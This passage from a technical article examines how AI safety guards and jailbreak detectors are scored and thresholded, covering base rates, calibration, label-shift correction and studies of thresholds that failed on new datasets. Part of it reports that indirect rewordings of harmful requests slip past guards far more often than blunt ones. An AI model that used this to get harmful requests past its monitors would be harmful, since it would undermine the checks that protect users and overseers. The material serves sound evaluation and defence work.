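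On datasets with very high base rates, a useful classifier can have a lower F1 than a program that flags every prompt. For the loose threshold, this happens once p exceeds 89%. In Fomin's benchmark, 90.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts are malicious. At that base rate, the loose threshold would have an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for flagging everything.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

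Researchers sometimes report other measures instead of F1. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful inputs flagged and the share of harmless inputs passed. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the labels. With q for the share of all inputs that the classifier flags, pT + (1 − p)F, the formulas are:

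accuracy = pT + (1 − p)(1 − F)

balanced accuracy = (T + 1 − F) / 2

MCC = (T − F) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

| Measure | Threshold | p = 50% | p = 7% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | loose | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | strict | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | loose | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | strict | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MCC | loose | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
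| MCC | strict | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Accuracy generally depends on the base rate p. The loose threshold is an exception only because it correctly classifies the same share of harmful and harmless inputs, 90% of each. At low base rates, accuracy is nearly useless, since a program that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate when one message in a thousand is harmful.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on p. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing among language models that grade other models' outputs, because the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the test set can't affect the choice. The paper also rejects macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, because both scores vary with the base rate. Averaging precision over the two classes has the same problem, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024).

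Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, and it gives a percentage point of T the same weight as a percentage point of F. In a million messages at a base rate of 0.1%, a point of T is 10 harmful messages and a point of F is 9,990 harmless ones. The loose threshold still has the higher balanced accuracy at that base rate, although it raises ten times as many false alarms as the strict one. This makes balanced accuracy a poor way to set a threshold for rare harm, though it is a reasonable way to compare classifiers across datasets.

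The Matthews correlation varies with p much as F1 does, and the strict threshold also overtakes the loose one on this metric. The advantage of the Matthews correlation over F1 is that, by the usual convention, flagging everything scores 0 at any base rate.

### Averaging F1 over several datasets

Many comparisons of guards summarize their results as an average F1. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis, working with NVIDIA, ranks guards by their mean F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Each dataset has equal weight so that ToxicChat, with 5,083 prompts, doesn't dominate the mean. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 200 of the 450 XSTest prompts (44%) are unsafe.

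Equal weights solve the problem of size but leave the problem of base rates. Suppose the example classifier had exactly the same T and F on every dataset. Its average F1 would still depend on which datasets the organisers had picked:

| Datasets in the average | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| One at 7%, one at 44% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| One at 7%, two at 44% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Two at 7%, one at 44% | 0.67 | 0.71 |

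Adding a nearly balanced dataset to the average puts the loose threshold ahead, and adding a second dataset like ToxicChat puts the strict one ahead. An all-harmful attack set would favour the loose threshold even more. A lead of a few hundredths may therefore reflect the choice of datasets more than the guard's quality.

Pooling all the prompts before calculating F1 doesn't help, because the pool has an arbitrary base rate of its own. Averaging T and F separately is better. In the example, the loose threshold's averages would be 0.90 for T and 0.10 for F under every combination in the table. Real guards have different error rates on different datasets, and an average hides those differences, but base rates don't affect the average. Artificial Analysis publishes recall and specificity, which is 1 − F, alongside its headline score. Readers can use those two figures to calculate precision for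 their own base rate, as a later section explains.

### Does a low F1 just mean a harder job?

One argument for F1 is that the score should fall when harm is rare, because finding 1,000 harmful messages among a million is harder than finding 1,000 among 2,000. At a base rate of 0.1%, a moderator reviewing the messages flagged at the loose threshold will see 111 false alarms for every harmful message. The F1 of 0.02 reflects some of this difficulty, which the balanced accuracy of 0.90 does not.

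The reply is right for one classifier on its own traffic, but it fails when people compare scores from different datasets, because F1 can be low either because harmful messages are rare or because the classifier is bad. The loose threshold has an F1 of 0.56 at a base rate of 7%. On balanced data, a classifier that catches 45% of harmful messages and flags 16% of harmless ones also has an F1 of 0.56, which is worse than the 0.67 it would get by flagging everything.

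A dataset can have a lower F1 even when its positive and negative examples are easier to tell apart. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) tests this with two artificial datasets, one easy and one hard. When both had the same share of positive examples, the easy dataset had the higher F1. Changing only those shares gave the hard dataset the higher F1.

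## Why the best threshold moves when the base rate moves

On the example classifier, the strict threshold has the higher F1 when fewer than 14.5% of messages are harmful. However, F1 doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. A developer who can roughly estimate this can derive the threshold from those estimates.

Write r for the probability that an input is harmful, A for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss. Flagging the input costs A if it is harmless, which comes to (1 − r)A on average. Letting it through costs rM on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

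r > A / (A + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a slightly more general version of this rule. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1, so the system should flag many inputs that are probably harmless. Elkan notes that a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

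Only the ratio of the costs matters, but the developer has to measure both from the same baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in the cost table of a published loan dataset. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A moderation team could make a similar mistake by counting review time only for false alarms, when correct flags take review time too. If review is the only cost of a flag and a miss costs twice as much, the right threshold is 0.5, but the team would calculate 0.33.

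The base rate does not appear in the cost rule. It matters because it changes r, the probability of harm behind a given score.

### Calibrated scores have a base rate built in

Formally, a score is calibrated if, for every value v that it can take,

P(harmful | score = v) = v

This can only be true for a particular population, because the share of harmful messages at each score falls with the base rate. For the example classifier's high scores, that share is the strict threshold's precision from the previous section:

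| Score | Harmful at a base rate of 50% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 38% | 5.7% |
| Middle | 77% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| Low | 10% | 0.11% | 0.011% |

A developer who calibrates the classifier on the benchmark would replace its three scores with probabilities of 0.98, 0.77 and 0.10. All three are much too high for the log, even though the classifier separates the two classes equally well in both datasets.

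The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Liu and colleagues found that this error varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation prompts and 68.1% on HarmBench's, while WildGuard's was 33.8% on OpenAI's and 6.3% on HarmBench's.

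This spread comes partly from base rates. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so a calibrated score would have to be 1 for all of them. Only a perfect classifier could meet that standard and also be calibrated on a mixed dataset. A low calibration error on an attack set mostly shows that the guard confidently labels prompts harmful.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

If only the base rate differs between two datasets, a short formula converts the scores. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define label shift as a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. With x for the text and y for its label,

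P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y), while P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y)

Because a classifier computes its score from the text alone, label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within each class. Every threshold therefore keeps its true-positive and false-positive rates, which the previous section's calculations relied on.

The correction is easiest to derive in odds, r / (1 − r). By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input with a given score is harmful are the product of two factors. One is how many times more often harmful inputs get that score than harmless ones do. The other is the odds of harm in the population as a whole. Label shift changes only the population odds, so

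new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Elkan proves an equivalent formula, as do Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

If a classifier is calibrated on data that are half harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an item is harmful are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the population odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the odds for that item fall to 9/99, a probability of about 8%. To have a 50% probability of being harmful, an item would need original odds of 99 to 1, or an original score of 0.99. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would need an original score of 0.999.

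For a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the logarithm of the odds is u − s, the gap between the two logits. Moving from a base rate of 50% to 1% subtracts 4.6 from every gap, and moving from 50% to 0.1% subtracts 6.9. The developer can either subtract this constant from the scores or add it to the threshold. Both give the same result because the correction never changes the order of the inputs. The formula also fits the Qwen team's experience that their guard became more permissive when they doubled the proportion of safe training examples, since a larger share of safe examples lowers the base-rate odds that a model learns.

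The correction works only if the scores were calibrated at the old base rate. Guards' raw scores usually aren't, so the developer first has to fit a calibration curve on labelled data. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b:

calibrated log-odds = a(u − s) + b

Temperature scaling, a popular shortcut, fits only the slope a. It can make an overconfident guard less confident, but it can't correct for a change in the base rate, because that change affects only the intercept b and temperature scaling leaves every input on the same side of 0.5.

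A more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits any curve that never falls. It can give inputs with different scores the same calibrated value, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), one model calibrated this way had a false-positive budget of 5% but could use only 2.5% on its own training data, because the next threshold would have added a whole block of tied inputs.

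### The F1 rule: half the best F1

Developers who tune for F1 follow a different rule, usually without knowing it. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

A simplified argument shows why. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of flags plus the number of harmful inputs. Flagging one more input, which is harmful with probability r, adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2r to the numerator. A fraction rises when the amount added to its numerator, divided by the amount added to its denominator, is larger than the fraction itself, so an extra flag raises F1 when r is greater than half of F1.

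The example classifier follows the rule:

- At a base rate of 50%, the best F1 is 0.90, from the loose threshold. Half of that is 0.45. Middle scores, at 77%, are above it and low scores, at 10%, are below.
- At 1%, the best F1 is 0.46, from the strict threshold. Half of that is 0.23. High scores, at 38%, are above it and middle scores, at 3.3%, are below.
- At the 14.5% crossover, both thresholds have an F1 of 0.72. The probability of harm for a middle score is 36%, exactly half of that, so flagging middle scores makes no difference.

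Under this rule, whether to flag an input depends, oddly, on the other inputs in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. Maximising F1 means flagging the item if it has the highest probability in its batch. It means not flagging the item in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 50%, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the cut-off about 1/3.

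If a classifier can't tell the classes apart at all, flagging everything gives the best F1, however rare the positives are. The paper examines this in a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 subject labels. Where the system had lost the features that identify a rare label, tuning for F1 made it apply that label frequently. A moderation team that tunes a separate threshold for F1 in each category of harm could likewise end up flagging every input for a category its classifier can't detect.

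Maximising F1 also implies a view about costs. If half of F1 is the cut-off A / (A + M), then

M / A = (2 − F1) / F1

On the balanced benchmark, where the best F1 is 0.90, choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 amounts to counting a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. This factor rises to 3.3 at a base rate of 1% and to 18 at 0.1%, although the harm of a missed message has not changed. The factor also rises when the classifier gets worse, which is hard to justify.

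### How thresholds move under different aims

A false-positive budget follows yet another logic. The false-positive rate depends only on harmless inputs, so under label shift a threshold that respects a 1% budget at one base rate respects it at all of them. The table shows the best choice for the example classifier under each aim:

| Aim | Base rate 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, a miss as bad as a false alarm | loose | flag nothing | flag nothing |
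| Lowest cost, a miss 5 times as bad | loose | strict | flag nothing |
| Lowest cost, a miss 50 times as bad | flag everything | loose | strict |
| Highest F1 | loose | strict | strict |
| False-positive rate of at most 1% | strict | strict | strict |

Under both the cost rule and the F1 rule, the best threshold gets stricter as harm becomes rarer, but under the cost rule it can become so strict that the classifier flags nothing. When misses and false alarms are equally bad and 1% of messages are harmful, even a high-scoring message is more likely to be harmless than harmful, so the best policy under the cost rule is to switch the classifier off. Under the F1 rule, the classifier always flags some messages, because flagging none gives an F1 of zero.

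The false-positive budget is the easiest target to carry to new data, but meeting it can be worse than having no classifier. Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and one message in a thousand is harmful. Among 100,000 messages, the strict threshold, which meets the 1% budget, then misses 40 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 999 false alarms. Together these errors are as bad as 1,199 false alarms. Flagging nothing would be less than half as bad, because missing all 100 harmful messages is equivalent to 500 false alarms.

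Some platforms set thresholds by precision. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) describes two common arrangements. For posts that users have reported, a model removes the clearly harmful ones and moderators review the rest. For all new posts, a model approves the clearly harmless ones and moderators review the rest. In both cases, the platform wants to automate as many decisions as it can while keeping the model about as precise as a human moderator.

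Precision falls as the base rate falls, so a threshold strict enough for automatically removing reported posts may be too loose for new posts, which are less often harmful. Automatically approving low-scoring posts becomes safer as harm gets rarer. For the example classifier, 90% of low-scoring messages are harmless at a base rate of 50%, and 99.9% are harmless at a base rate of 1%. This helps explain why platforms automate removal for reported posts and approval for new ones.

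### Estimating an unknown base rate from scores

All of these adjustments require the new base rate, and labelling a random sample is expensive when harm is rare. The two main methods for estimating the base rate from unlabelled data both assume label shift.

Black-box shift estimation (Lipton, Wang and Smola) extends the flag-count correction in the section on base rates to any number of classes. The developer measures on labelled data how often the classifier gives each verdict to each class, then solves for the class shares that would produce its verdicts on the new data. The scores need not be calibrated. The method requires labelled examples of every class, which rules out single-class datasets. The classifier's verdicts must also differ between classes at least some of the time, and the less they differ, the larger the error. Any negative estimates are set to zero.

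Saerens and colleagues use expectation maximization, or EM, which works with the scores themselves:

1. Start with the base rate of the labelled data as a first guess.
2. Use the odds formula to correct every score in the new data for the current guess.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Step 3 works because the average of calibrated scores equals the base rate. Suppose the example classifier's scores are calibrated on balanced data and the new log is 1% harmful. The estimate is 17.6% after the first pass, then 7.4%, 4.0% and 2.7% after the next three. It falls to 1.2% after ten passes and, with enough data, settles at 1%.

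In experiments by Saerens and colleagues, EM usually estimated the base rate better than verdict counting did. They trained small neural networks on balanced data and tested them at other base rates. On an artificial dataset where 10% of cases were positive, EM estimated 14.7% and verdict counting 18.1%. On diabetes data with a true rate of 20%, the estimates were 24.8% and 31.3%. Correcting the scores with EM's estimate raised accuracy on the diabetes data from 67.4% to 76.3%, while the true base rate would have given 78.3%. On liver-disease data, however, verdict counting came closer to the true rate.

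These results are less encouraging for moderation. At the lowest base rate tested, 10%, EM's estimate was almost five percentage points too high. An error of that size would be small for a common disease, but for a harm that occurs in one message in a thousand, it would be almost 50 times the true rate.

Later work showed that EM depends heavily on calibration. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, compared EM with black-box estimation and a refined version of that method on images of digits, everyday objects and diabetic eye disease. EM did best when they first calibrated the scores with a method that, like Platt scaling, includes a constant for each class. Temperature scaling alone left a systematic bias. They also proved that EM can't get stuck at a false optimum, as Saerens and colleagues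 had feared it might.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that verdict counting loses information that EM uses, because it treats a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.99. In their tests, the mean squared error of EM's approach was two to ten times lower. But they show, in a two-class example, that the error of EM's approach grows in proportion to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. A move from a balanced benchmark to a log with one harmful message in a thousand is close to the largest shift possible.

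The comparison between these methods is still unsettled. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) starts from the classifier's most confident predictions and updates its estimate one input at a time. It beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard ten-class image datasets in which the researchers created the shift by resampling. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) notes that most tests of these methods use fairly small datasets and rarely consider imbalanced training data. Results on image benchmarks therefore give a moderation team little evidence of how well any of the methods would estimate a base rate of 0.1%.

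### When scores within a class change

The larger problem is the assumption of label shift. This assumption holds by construction when a researcher randomly removes harmful examples from one dataset, but it is much less plausible when the benchmark and the traffic come from different sources.

Lipton, Wang and Smola justify the assumption with the example of an epidemic, which changes how many people have pneumonia but not what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. In moderation, annotators assign labels by reading the text and applying a policy, so the text determines the label, although one could argue that harmful intent also produces harmful prompts, as a disease produces symptoms.

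*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) shows that an estimate of the base rate can be far off if it relies on the wrong assumption about what stays stable between datasets. If labels produce texts, the distribution of scores within each class may stay stable, which is called label shift. If texts determine labels, the calibration curve, which gives the share of harmful inputs at each score, may stay stable instead, although this requires further assumptions. In one simulation with a weak classifier, the calibration curve was stable and the true base rate was 33%, but a method that assumed label shift estimated 98%. In another, label shift was real and the true rate was 60%, but a method that assumed a stable calibration curve estimated 24%. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused errors of only about three to seven percentage points.

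The way builders collect safety data also violates the label shift assumption. Saerens and colleagues require training examples to be chosen by class, not by content. The active learning that Markov and colleagues used breaks this condition because it selects texts by their scores. Wu and Resnick warn against measuring within-class score distributions directly on such a sample. A team that recorded how it sampled can reweight the examples to correct the distortion. Attack sets can't be reweighted this way, because the prompts were written or selected for other reasons and there is no traffic to weight them back to.

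Harmful prompts in attack sets are often explicit requests for weapons or elaborate jailbreaks, while most of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual. Even if a guard scores each type of harm consistently, its true-positive rate changes with the mix of harms. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes estimating the shares of such subclasses from unlabelled data. This only relaxes the assumption, because the distribution of inputs within each subclass must still stay the same, and a new kind of jailbreak doesn't belong to any of the existing subclasses.

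Harmless prompts differ too. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that curated instructions can be very different from what real users type into a chatbot. A change in how scores are distributed within the harmful or the harmless class is called score shift. To see what it does to the corrections, suppose that the example classifier meets less obvious harm and slightly stranger harmless messages in the log than on the benchmark:

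| Score | Harmful, benchmark | Harmful, log | Harmless, benchmark | Harmless, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 30% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 9% | 9% |
| Low | 10% | 30% | 90% | 89% |

The true base rate in the log is 1%, and 13% of high-scoring messages are harmful. A team that knows the base rate and corrects its benchmark scores would estimate that 38% of high-scoring messages are harmful. A team that estimates the base rate from the strict threshold's flags would get 2.2%, which would raise the estimate to 57%. If this second team considers misses and false alarms equally bad, it will flag every high-scoring message, and 87% of its flags will be wrong.

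The team would have trouble noticing that its estimate is wrong. Lipton, Wang and Smola suggest reweighting the labelled data to match the estimated base rate, then checking whether the reweighted data resemble the new data. In the example, the simplest version of this test is to compare the estimates from different thresholds. The loose threshold gives 2.0% and the other gives 2.2%, a gap that chance could explain in a sample of 10,000 messages. The test therefore passes, even though both estimates are about twice the true rate. A failed test is good evidence of score shift, but a test can pass because a wrong base rate happens to fit the data.

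Lipton, Wang and Smola nevertheless recommend their correction as one of the first things to try, even when label shift doesn't hold. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports evidence against that advice. When medical images came from different scanners and the class shares also changed, black-box estimation lowered macro-F1 in all 18 test scenarios, by 0.035 on average. Part of the loss comes from the measure, since the correction favours common classes and macro-F1 gives rare ones equal weight. But the paper also found that the estimated class shares were unreliable, because the scanners had changed the features the classifier used.

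Score shift can preserve the order of the inputs or destroy it. If the scores of both classes rise by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount restores the old error rates. If harmful and harmless inputs now get similar scores, no threshold or calibration curve can separate them. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found both kinds of shift in scores for harmful intent, and found that changes in the base rate explained only part of the movement in thresholds. It also shows how a dataset can hide the second kind. When only one class's prompts were written in code, a simple measure of how random the characters looked separated the classes almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on ordinary prompts.

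A threshold set by a false-positive budget needs no correction under label shift, but it can exceed that budget if the scores of harmless inputs shift. In the example, the strict threshold flags 2% of the log's harmless messages, twice its budget, at any base rate.

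## What happened when thresholds were carried to new datasets

The false-positive rate is a good test of whether a threshold carries over to a new dataset, because the base rate doesn't affect it. If a threshold flags 5% of harmless inputs in one dataset and 20% in another, either harmless inputs score higher in the second dataset or one of the samples was too small. Several teams ran this test in 2026, and most of the thresholds they moved exceeded the false-positive limit they were set to meet. The worst had a false-positive rate almost sixteen times the limit.

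### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four detectors use the chat model's internal computations. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect analyses activations, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth detector instead measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model.

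The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, all typed by real users. With Llama-2, MTK's threshold still flagged close to 5% of new Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, the MTK thresholds flagged 11.6% of harmless prompts with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

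Of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model, 19 exceeded the false-positive budget on ToxicChat and 19 did on WildChat. The exception on both datasets was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 2.6% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks at the same threshold.

A threshold based on 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the false-positive rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 ToxicChat results were higher than that. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, MTK raised fewer false alarms than it did with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

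The main cause was that Dolly prompts score lower than prompts from real users, so a threshold set just above the Dolly scores is too low for real users' prompts. Two of the detectors, MTK and the linear probe, also used Dolly prompts as reference examples of harmless text, which probably lowered their scores for other Dolly prompts even further. Thresholds moved between ToxicChat and WildChat worked better, though not perfectly.

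### Images, regulations and alarming words

Four other studies moved thresholds between very different kinds of data.

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* tested seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It set thresholds on 8,109 images from UnsafeBench, then applied them to new UnsafeBench images and to HoliSafe-Bench, where the model judges an image together with a user's request.

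In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two vision-language models and carried thresholds between VSCBench and MSSBench in both directions. Both benchmarks are meant to test requests that are harmful with one picture and harmless with another.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied detectors that check whether a text breaks a written rule. They built a probe from the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating texts. They set a threshold in each of 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and health privacy, and tested it in the other 19, for a total of 380 transfers.

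Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Karne then tested the guards at those thresholds on 250 harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Study | Threshold set on | Tested on | Budget | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
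| *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* | UnsafeBench | new UnsafeBench images | 5% | 5.4% to 6.0% |
| *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench | 5% | 16.2% to 19.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | VSCBench | MSSBench | 5% | 1.7% to 13.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MSSBench | VSCBench | 5% | 55.0% to 79.5% |
| Sadhu and colleagues | one regulatory domain | another domain | 5% | median 7%, 95th percentile 26% to 31% |
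| Karne, guards as released | WildChat | XSTest | 1% | 0% to 4% |
| Karne, fine-tuned guards | WildChat | XSTest | 1% | 4.8% to 13.7% |

The UnsafeBench thresholds worked on new images from the same source but overshot their target more than threefold on HoliSafe-Bench. Detection of unsafe inputs was also higher there, at 40.7% compared with 29.7% on UnsafeBench when scores were averaged over 15 wordings of the instruction. Both harmful and harmless inputs were more likely to exceed the threshold on HoliSafe-Bench, so it was in effect looser.

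Calibrating the scores on UnsafeBench labels didn't prevent this. The two calibrated versions flagged 17.4% and 19.5% of HoliSafe-Bench's safe inputs, although both were better calibrated there than the uncalibrated average. Scores can be closer to the true probabilities on average and still be wrong near the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues found that the false-positive rate depended on the direction of the move. Their method flagged at most 13.6% of harmless inputs when moved from VSCBench to MSSBench, but more than half when moved the other way. A team that tested only the first move might have concluded that thresholds carry over tolerably well.

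The compliance probe did better, with a median false alarm rate of 7%, close to the target. But in one transfer out of twenty it flagged at least a quarter of the compliant texts. Some of this spread is probably noise, because the test sets had only 16 to 100 pairs of compliant and violating texts. With 16 compliant texts, a single false alarm adds 6 percentage points to the rate. Sadhu and colleagues reduced the effect of this noise by reporting the 95th percentile instead of the worst case.

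In Karne's experiment, the released guards raised few false alarms on XSTest, a dataset built to provoke them. Qwen3Guard flagged one prompt in 250. Developers may have had XSTest in mind when they trained their guards, so this is weaker evidence about other unusual prompts. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests, its false-positive rate on XSTest rose to between 4.8% and 13.7%, depending on the training data. Karne reset each fine-tuned version's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat, so a check on WildChat alone would have missed the increase.

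Rewording harmless prompts can push a classifier over its false-positive budget. One of the fine-tuned guards flagged 0.7% of new WildChat prompts as users had written them, and 16.1% after a language model had made them less direct. All the indirect prompts in its training data were harmful, so it had learned to associate indirectness with harm. Adding harmless prompts at several levels of directness to the training data reduced the 16.1% rate to 1.1%.

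### Detection changes too

A threshold that stays within its budget on new data may still catch a different share of the harmful content. Karne produced an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests, and language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. The thresholds were kept at the 1% setting from WildChat.

| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Direct | Blunt |
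|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |

Recall measured on an attack set full of blunt requests would be far higher than recall on indirect requests. The indirect requests matter more in practice, because the chat model in the experiment answered 53% of them and only 2% of the blunt ones.

In the compliance audit, the guards' thresholds were too strict for the new data. Sadhu and colleagues ran four guards trained for general safety, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, on texts about regulatory violations. At their original thresholds, the guards caught between 8% and 22% of the violations, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.27. Setting new thresholds with ten labelled pairs from each domain raised the F1 scores to between 0.54 and 0.77.

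This recovery is less impressive than it looks, because half the texts in each domain are violations and a program that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Two of the four guards, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from HarmBench, stayed below that even with thresholds set using all the available labels.

### Separating base rates from score shift

Thresholds tuned for F1 are harder to interpret, because a change in the base rate moves them even if no scores change. Fomin's benchmark of malicious prompts contains examples of thresholds moved by changes in the base rate and by changes in the scores. For each of the 17 datasets, Fomin trained a probe on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out.

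The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Best threshold | F1 lost by using 0.5 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95.3% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Deepset | 37.2% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Jayavibhav | 49.7% | 0.73 | less than 0.01 | 0.66 |

The base rate is enough to explain BIPIA's threshold of 0.01. Fewer than 5% of its prompts are harmless, so false alarms barely affect F1, and flagging nearly everything gives the best score. Fomin's figures imply an F1 of roughly 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.94 at 0.01, which is still lower than the F1 from flagging everything. The true optimum is therefore probably below 0.01, where the search seems to have stopped.

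Base rates can't explain Deepset's threshold. Deepset has a lower base rate than Jayavibhav, so it would need the stricter threshold if scores behaved the same in both datasets. Instead, its best threshold is far looser, at 0.01 compared with 0.73. Lowering Deepset's threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 only adds flags, which can improve F1 only if enough of the newly flagged prompts are attacks. Many of Deepset's attacks must therefore score between 0.01 and 0.5, so scores have shifted within the harmful class. The exact optimum is uncertain because Deepset has only 546 prompts, about 200 of them malicious, but the gap between the two thresholds is too wide to dismiss.

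The single-class datasets provide cleaner evidence, because the base rate affects neither recall nor the false-positive rate. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the probe produced these rates:

| Harmless datasets | False-positive rate | Malicious datasets | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% | InjecAgent | 98.9% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% | AdvBench | 90.8% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% | Mosscap | 79.4% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% | LLMail | 71.4% |
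| Enron | 17.4% | Yanismiraoui | 55.8% |
| | | HarmBench | 42.8% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the same threshold caught more than twice as many in one as in the other. Among the harmless sets, Dolly had the fewest false alarms, as it did for most of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. A developer who sets a threshold on Dolly will probably underestimate false alarms on almost any other source.

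Much of the difference comes from whether the probe was trained on data from the same source. When the training data included other emails from the Enron corpus, the probe flagged about 0.8% of new Enron emails instead of 17.4%. Recall on new Mosscap prompts was 99.5% when the probe had been trained on Mosscap, compared with 79.4% when it hadn't. The usual test on held-out examples from the training sources would have missed both problems.

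Detection rates also depended on the underlying language model. On InjecAgent, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks, while the one for the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer who switches to another chat model needs to test the threshold again.

Calibration also varies between datasets, as Liu and colleagues found in 2024, but base rates explain part of the variation they measured. In the compliance audit, the base rate is the same in every domain, since half the texts in each are violations. Sadhu and colleagues calibrated their probe with Platt scaling and found an average error of 2.3% within a domain and 15.6% across domains.

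### Resetting the threshold on harmless inputs

The standard repair is to keep the classifier and apply the quantile rule again to harmless inputs from the new source. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, the developer sets the new threshold at the 95th percentile of those inputs' scores, then measures the actual rate on other harmless inputs from the same source. This method doesn't require calibrated scores or an estimate of the base rate.

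Zhang and colleagues applied it to all 16 of their transfers, across two models, two directions and four layers. The false-positive rates had ranged from 1.7% to 79.5%, and afterwards all were between 4.2% and 5.1%. A rate of about 5% was guaranteed, because the team set and tested each threshold on the same harmless inputs.

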